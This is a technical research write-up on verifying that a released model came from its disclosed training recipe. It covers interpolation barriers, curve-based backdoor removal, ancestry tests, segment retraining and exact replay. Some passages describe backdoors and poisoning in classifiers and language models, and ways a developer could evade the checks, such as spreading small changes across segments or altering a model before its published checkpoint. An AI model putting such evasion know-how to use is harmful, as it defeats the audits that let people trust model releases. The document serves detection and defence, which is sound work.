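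The endpoints' accuracy on ordinary images may be more useful to a verifier than these paths. In Min and colleagues' main tests with ResNet-18, an untampered classifier had 95.1% accuracy on these images, and classifiers with four kinds of backdoor had between 94.0% and 94.9%. Summers and Dinneen found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points among honest runs of a different, smaller network. If ResNet-18 varied by the same amount, a verifier could easily distinguish the largest drop (1.1 points) from normal variation between runs, but not the smallest (0.2 points).

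### Curved paths for repair

Other researchers have used paths between models to remove backdoors, not to detect them. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, the user has two tampered models and a small set of clean images. The user fixes the two models as the ends of a quadratic curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

and trains the middle point θ₁₂ so that models along the curve have low loss on the clean images. The user then picks a model from the curve, usually near one end.

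On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had 88% ordinary accuracy, and the backdoor worked on 1.1% of triggered images, compared with at least 98% at both ends of the curve. With 50 clean images, ordinary accuracy fell to 63%, but the backdoor's success rate was still 2.5%. Fine-tuning one model on the same 50 images gave 46% ordinary accuracy and a 2.8% backdoor success rate. Adding random noise to the weights instead destroyed most of the ordinary accuracy and left the backdoor largely intact.

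The same method repaired models whose weights had been edited directly to make them misclassify selected images. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had 92% ordinary accuracy and made none of the planted errors.

The experiment gives a clear case of a barrier that depends on the data. Along a single curve, the error on triggered images rises from almost nothing to nearly 100% and falls back, while the error on clean images stays low. The endpoints have similar errors on triggered images, so this is a barrier under either formula. However, these results don't show that a verifier could find an edit by interpolation. The curve is flat on clean images because the user trained it to be, and such curves connect almost any two competent models. The two tampered models also came from separate training runs, whereas a release and a rerun share a checkpoint.

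The repair depends on the two ends being different enough. If the user has only one tampered model, *Bridging Mode Connectivity* suggests fine-tuning a copy on clean images and using it as the other end. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this often fails. In the case the paper illustrates, a backdoored model and its lightly fine-tuned copy lay in the same basin, and the loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve, so every model on it kept the backdoor. Curve-based repair brought the backdoor's success rate below 15% in only one of 16 backdoor settings on CIFAR-10.

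Peng and colleagues instead reorder the neurons of a copy so that they correspond as little as possible to the original's. The copy computes the same function but lies in a different basin. The repair then has two stages:

1. The user trains a curve between the original and the reordered copy on clean images and takes a model from near the middle. Its loss is high on triggered images, but also somewhat high on ordinary ones.
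2. The user realigns that model's neurons with the original's and trains a second curve between the two. A model from this curve recovers most of the ordinary accuracy while keeping a high loss on triggered images.

Three rounds of this, with fine-tuning in between, brought the success rate below 15% in all 16 settings. Ordinary accuracy ended between 88.5% and 91.7%, usually a few points lower than before.

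This method works because it creates a barrier between two models that behave identically and previously had none between them. The backdoor was present at both ends of the path throughout. The failure of the simpler repair, fine-tuning, matters more for the release test, because it changed the model without creating a barrier on ordinary or triggered images, at least along a curve.

### Larger changes

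A developer might also depart from the disclosed recipe in ways that change the whole model, such as stopping training early. The release would then probably have no conventional barrier to a finished rerun. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* cites a 2014 finding by Goodfellow and colleagues that loss generally falls steadily along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. A release partway through training should be easier to connect than the untrained network. But if most of the fall comes near the end, the loss along the path can still lie above the straight line between the endpoint losses, so B_line might be positive. The release's higher loss would be a clearer sign that training stopped early.

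A developer may be able to make large undisclosed changes to how a language model responds without creating a barrier. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) combines an "Instruct" model with a "Thinking" model, which reasons at greater length before it answers. The paper argues that mixtures of the two are well-behaved and attributes this to linear mode connectivity. If that is right, there is no barrier between the two models even though they respond differently.

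Replacing the model with one from a separate run usually does create a barrier, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* showed for language models. The kinds of change compare as follows, for ordinary evaluation data and without alignment unless noted:

| Change | Barrier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One fact edited | None expected | Calculation only |
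| Fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate | Usually none | Image classifiers, after alignment |
| Different post-training | None, by one account | Language models |
| Training stopped early | Probably little or none | Paths from initial to final weights |
| Fine-tuning at a large learning rate | Yes | Image classifiers, after alignment |
| Model from a separate run | Usually very high | Image classifiers and language models |
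| Neurons reordered | Often high, with identical behaviour | Image classifiers |

Most of the evidence for small changes compares a model with its own descendant, so the honest difference r is zero, but a verifier has to compare the release with a separate rerun. In the L-shaped valley described earlier, the loss could stay flat along the line from a rerun to the honest version of a release, and along the line from that version to the edited one, but rise along the line from the rerun to the edited release, which cuts across the corner. An edit that creates no barrier by itself might therefore create one in the test, though it can add at most 2K‖δ‖.

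A verifier could test whether an edit creates a barrier by making the suspected kind of edit to one of its own reruns and interpolating between the edited copy and the other reruns. If the edited copy showed no higher barrier than the unedited reruns, a barrier test couldn't detect that kind of edit under that recipe. For a single changed fact or a short fine-tuning run, making the edited copy would take very little compute compared with the reruns.

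## What a shared basin shows about a release

If a verifier finds no barrier between a release and the honest reruns, the developer may still have departed from the disclosed recipe, because several kinds of dishonest release would give the same result. A developer who followed the recipe exactly may also produce a release that does show a barrier.

### Five releases

Imagine that a developer publishes a checkpoint from after the stability onset, the data and code for the rest of training, and a final model. The verifier trains reruns from the checkpoint and interpolates between them and the release, without aligning any neurons. The release could have any of these histories:

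| History of the release | Expected barrier to the reruns | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest run | None | Yes |
| Honest run with a small edit | None | No |
| Same recipe, another initialization | High | Depends on the claim |
| Honest run with undisclosed fine-tuning | Usually none | No |
| Run altered before the published checkpoint | None | No |

Expecting an honest release to show no barrier to any rerun assumes that the recipe's honest runs all share a basin. With a recipe like BERT fine-tuning, where honest runs can end up in either of two basins, even an honest release might show a barrier to some reruns.

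The earlier calculations suggest that a small edit leaves the release in the same basin as the honest retraining. Measuring functional distance could still reveal the edit, but only on inputs that activate it.

The developer of the release from another initialization may have used exactly the disclosed data, code and settings, then published a checkpoint from a different run by mistake. The test would flag this release because barriers between language models from separate runs are very large. The developer would be wrong to claim that the release continues from the published checkpoint, but a claim only about the training data and settings would still be true.

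Undisclosed fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but fine-tuned image classifiers usually stayed linearly connected to the originals at small or medium learning rates. The verifier's best chance of detecting such fine-tuning is again to measure functional distance on topics it might have covered.

When the alteration comes before the published checkpoint, even functional distance fails, because every rerun inherits the alteration. More reruns don't help either.

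The widely used model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the wrong data, probably by accident. Its documentation says it was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it and other Pythia models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Language models tend to give slightly higher probability to text they saw later in training, so a model's probabilities carry a faint record of the order of its data. The probabilities from pythia-2.8b-deduped correlated with the data order of the version that still had its duplicates. The p-value, the chance of evidence at least this strong if the model had no connection to that data order, was about 10⁻⁶⁰. A rerun from one of the model's intermediate checkpoints would inherit the effects of the wrong data up to that point.

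### Evidence of common ancestry

The four releases with little or no expected barrier all descend from the published checkpoint. A shared basin is evidence of that descent, but it provides little information about what else happened to the release.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Out of 1,000 releases, say 800 are honest, 100 have a small edit, and 100 come from a separate run. Honest and edited releases each pass the barrier test 95% of the time, and those from a separate run pass 1% of the time. Then 856 releases pass:

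| Type of release | Before the test | Among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 88.8% |
| Small edit | 10% | 11.1% |
| Separate run | 10% | 0.1% |

Passing the test almost rules out a separate training run, but the ratio of honest to edited releases stays at eight to one. Edited releases therefore make up a slightly larger share of the releases that pass than of all releases tested.

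Inferring shared ancestry from a shared basin is fairly sound at ordinary network widths, provided that the verifier hasn't aligned the models' neurons. Shared ancestry can be easy to overlook. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that a well-known pair of connected ResNet-50 classifiers from 2018 had both been fine-tuned from one pre-trained model, so they were not independent.

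The absence of a barrier also indicates roughly when two models diverged. Runs that share only their initial weights usually have a barrier between them, so connected models probably diverged after the stability onset. However, a release could connect to every rerun even if it branched from the same run before or after the published checkpoint that the developer says it came from.

Interpolation also doesn't show which of two related models came first, because the path is the same from either end. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from detecting whether models are related. It describes an earlier method, MoTHer, which uses weight distance to place models in a family tree and a statistic on extreme weight values to determine the direction of each link.

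### An early or a late branching point

A later branching point makes the test more sensitive to anything that happens after it, because the reruns have less time to drift apart and the honest difference r between them is smaller. Suppose reruns from a checkpoint at 20% of training end up 30 units apart, and reruns from one at 99% end up 3 units apart. An edit of 4 units at right angles to the honest difference would raise the distance from 30 to 30.3 in the first case and from 3 to 5 in the second.

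The drawback of the late test is that it checks only the last 1% of training. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points are enough to add a backdoor to a language model, so a dishonest developer could easily add one during the first 99%.

Traces of early training can last a long time, so honest training after the checkpoint may not remove an earlier alteration. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the data order of a model's first pass through its data after 544 billion more tokens of training (p < 10⁻¹⁰), and in another model after 2.3 trillion more tokens (p < 10⁻⁴). These statistical traces are tiny and spread over millions of tokens of queries. They don't show that a backdoor would still work after further training, but they make it unsafe to assume that it wouldn't.

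Moving the branching point earlier can't fully solve the problem. Honest reruns that branch before the stability onset have barriers between them, so for most recipes, full-length reruns can't be used to check the initial stretch of training.

### Retraining between checkpoints

If the developer has published many checkpoints, the verifier can instead check each segment of training between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains to the step of the next, compares the result with the published weights, and then restarts from those weights. Restarting means that differences due to numerical noise can grow over only one segment. Retraining every segment covers the whole run, so any alteration must fall within a segment the verifier has checked.

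Let W_{i−1} and W_i be the published weights at the two ends of segment i, and let Ŵ_i be the verifier's result. Choi and colleagues use a reproduction error from the proof-of-learning literature:

e_i = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)

The error is the distance between the two runs' final weights divided by the average distance that training moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights 10 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. A loss barrier is less useful here because two models that have trained separately for only a short time are usually too close for the loss to rise much between them.

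To test the method, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In one segment they secretly added 50% more data from the same source, or 5% more from a collection of computer code. With either addition, the published checkpoint was further from the retrained one than honest repetitions were from each other. Both additions also caused a visible jump in how far the weights moved during that segment, so a verifier would know where to look. Smaller additions in a few segments would go undetected.

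The first segment starts from the initial weights, which the verifier can regenerate from the seed. But a dishonest developer could choose a convenient seed, or arrange the data to steer training. Choi and colleagues propose computing the seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed would set both the initial weights and the data order, so changing a single example would change both completely.

#### How many segments to check

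Retraining every segment once takes as much compute as the original run, although many verifiers could share the work. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, check a random sample instead. If a fraction s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of the segments are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. This works only if the developer commits to the checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will draw. Otherwise, the developer could train those segments honestly and invent the rest.

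Sampling is much less effective against an alteration confined to one segment. If there are 100 segments, the verifier has to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of including the altered one. The last segment is always worth checking, because a change to the finished model would appear there as a difference between the release and a model retrained from the last checkpoint.

Picking the right segment also won't reveal an alteration that falls within the tolerance for honest noise. Seddik and colleagues found that backdoors can be that small. A patient developer could also spread a larger change over many segments. Numerical noise that moves the weights by 1 unit per segment in random directions adds up to about 10 units over 100 segments. A deliberate push of half a unit per segment in the same direction adds up to 50. Both totals assume that training neither amplifies nor undoes these changes.

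#### How many reruns to make

A reproduction error, like a barrier, has to be compared with a baseline from honest runs. An error of 0.1 would be alarming if honest repetitions of that segment gave errors between 0.01 and 0.02, but ordinary if they gave errors between 0.05 and 0.15.

Checking many segments requires a stricter threshold for each. If each segment has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, an honest run with 100 segments has a 99.4% chance of causing at least one false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the rate for each segment must be about 1 in 2,000. A test based only on ranks would need 1,999 reruns of every segment to reach that rate.

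Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by pooling errors across segments. Their verifier trains one complete reference run, repeats segments of it, and uses the resulting errors to set a single tolerance for the whole submission. In tests on three small networks with up to 500,000 weights, they rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. The approach assumes that one tolerance suits every segment. That would need checking for a large language model, because its sensitivity to noise changes with the learning rate during training.

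### Other tests of ancestry

If a shared basin mainly shows common ancestry, a verifier might prefer a method designed to detect ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes a test that needs only the two sets of weights. In a basic version, the test finds the best match between the hidden neurons of the two models. If the models are related, each neuron matches the one in the same position in the other model, while for unrelated models the best match is a random shuffle. A rank correlation between the matched positions then gives an exact p-value.

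The study covered 21 models with the Llama 2 7B architecture. Of their 210 pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values, many of them too small for a 64-bit number to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

The test treats models as unrelated if their initial weights were drawn separately, whatever data they trained on. Two OLMo models trained on the same data from separate initializations had p-values between 0.027 and 0.93 across several checkpoints and versions of the test, about what chance would produce. The test is therefore a useful follow-up when a verifier finds a barrier. A tiny p-value would mean that the release shares an ancestor with the reruns but has left their basin, while an unremarkable one would suggest a separate run.

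Reordering a model's neurons after training defeats the basic version of the test. A more robust version uses the two sets of incoming weights that each hidden neuron has in many language models. It matches the two models' neurons once by each set and checks whether the matchings agree, as they should for related models regardless of neuron order. Its results behave like p-values in experiments, but unlike the basic version's, they are not guaranteed to.

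The weight test is quicker than interpolation and gives a clearer result, but interpolation also shows roughly when two runs diverged. Runs that share only their initial weights count as related under the weight test, but usually have a loss barrier between them.

Other methods need no access to the release's weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same short prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. If a model agrees with its suspected parent significantly more often than with any of a set of control models, the method classifies it as derived from that parent. On more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the reported relationships were real, and the method found 80–90% of the real ones. *Witness Overlap* reports corresponding figures of 99.32% and 91.25% for an output-based test on its own set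 of models.

Agreement between outputs is weaker evidence for a release test than these figures suggest. Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can agree without being related. A model trained with the same recipe from another initialization is an extreme case. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2.

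The data-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids this confusion because two runs on the same data leave different records if each shuffles it separately. The test requires the order of the developer's training data and a way to estimate the probabilities that the release assigns to examples. For most of the Pythia and OLMo fine-tunes tested, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸. The few models that came closest to evading detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

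None of these tests would clear an edited or fine-tuned release, since it really is descended from the right run.

### Checks on the training itself

Catching a small edit reliably requires removing the noise that hides it. Srivastava and colleagues do this by having the trainer compute in higher precision, round after each operation, and record the rounding direction whenever another GPU might round the other way. An auditor who repeats the training and copies those decisions gets exactly the same weights. This worked for complete training runs of a ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning a 117-million-weight GPT-2, across three types of GPU.

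If an honest retraining matches exactly, even a small edit changes the result. Both sides store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, where each entry is a hash of the entries below it. Comparing the trees from the top down finds the first checkpoint that differs, in about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint and that one.

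The trainer could cheat by recording false rounding decisions, but would gain little. The auditor needs the recorded decision only about 20 to 25 times per step, and each choice is between two neighbouring numbers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer could pick a favourable model from the possible results but couldn't insert a backdoor of the trainer's choice. They leave a full analysis to future work.

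Donaghy and colleagues need no rounding records, because every supported chip performs its sums in the same order. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps of their model's pre-training, and an auditor with a single consumer device can replay any one step. They expect many people to check different steps and together cover the whole run. *Verde* (2025), which introduced the arithmetic library behind this work, reports that the library slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed, and instead offers a gradient check that tolerates numerical variation.

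When a verifier can't replay training exactly, it can still test whether the disclosed data were used. Choi and colleagues found that a language model's loss on an example is unusually low just after it has trained on that example, and then gradually rises. So a verifier can measure the loss on a sample of the data claimed for each segment and check that it drops at the right checkpoint. This exposes invented checkpoints and large omissions, but not extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra examples to test. The method also misses small, direct changes to the weights.

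| Check | What a positive result supports | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation to reruns | Common ancestor, probably after the stability onset | Weights, a checkpoint, data, code, several reruns |
| Weight test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Common ancestor, possibly only the initialization | Both models' weights |
| Output test of Nikolić and colleagues | Probable descent from a given model | Queries and control models |
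| Data-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues | Dependence on one particular training run | Ordered training data and queries |
| Loss and retraining tests of Choi and colleagues | Most of the claimed data were used, in the claimed order | Ordered data, code and intermediate checkpoints |
| Exact replay by Srivastava and colleagues | The disclosed recipe produced exactly these weights | Rounding records and a full repetition of training |

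Of these checks, only exact replay from the initial weights would catch all three kinds of release, the edited, the fine-tuned and the previously altered, but the developer has to prepare for it before training starts. The interpolation test requires much less preparation and provides correspondingly weaker evidence.

### What the test would cost

A common estimate for the compute needed to train a language model is six operations per weight per token, two for running the model and four for working out the changes to its weights. For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens, this gives

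6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

Evaluating a mixture only involves running it, at two operations per weight per token. For 30 mixtures on an interpolation path, each tested on 10 million tokens, the total is

30 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

Training takes about 40,000 times as much compute as evaluating the path. On GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (an assumed speed), evaluating the path would take about 3 GPU-hours and one full training run about 117,000. Nineteen reruns and one release make 190 pairs, and interpolating between all of them would take less than 0.5% of the original run's compute.

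Almost all the expense is therefore in the reruns, and the branching point determines how large it is. Here is the compute for the reruns as a multiple of the original training:

| Branching point | Five reruns | Nineteen reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of training | 4 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The rank rule wrongly flags one honest release in six with five reruns, and one in twenty with nineteen. A verifier who wants the lower rate while using less compute than the original training has to branch the reruns after about 95% of that training. Choi and colleagues reject even a single full repetition as a routine check, because a government that audited every developer this way would need as much compute as all of them combined.

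Their loss tests, by contrast, take about 1.3% of the original compute if they sample 1% of the data, or around 1,500 GPU-hours for this model. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional compute. Exact replay with rounding records took Srivastava and colleagues' auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. For GPT-2, the records took up 18 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens. At that rate, 4 trillion tokens would produce about 140 million gigabytes, and a larger model would need more for each token. The auditor needs very few of those records, but the trainer can't yet tell in advance which ones.

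Some of the training needed to test late branching points has already been done. Kuditipudi and colleagues used public checkpoints of OLMo 2 that its developers had trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, roughly the last 1% of pre-training. Three have 1 billion weights and three have 7 billion. Interpolating between the three larger ones would take about 9 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above and no further training. This would show how high the barriers are between honest runs of that recipe that branch this late.
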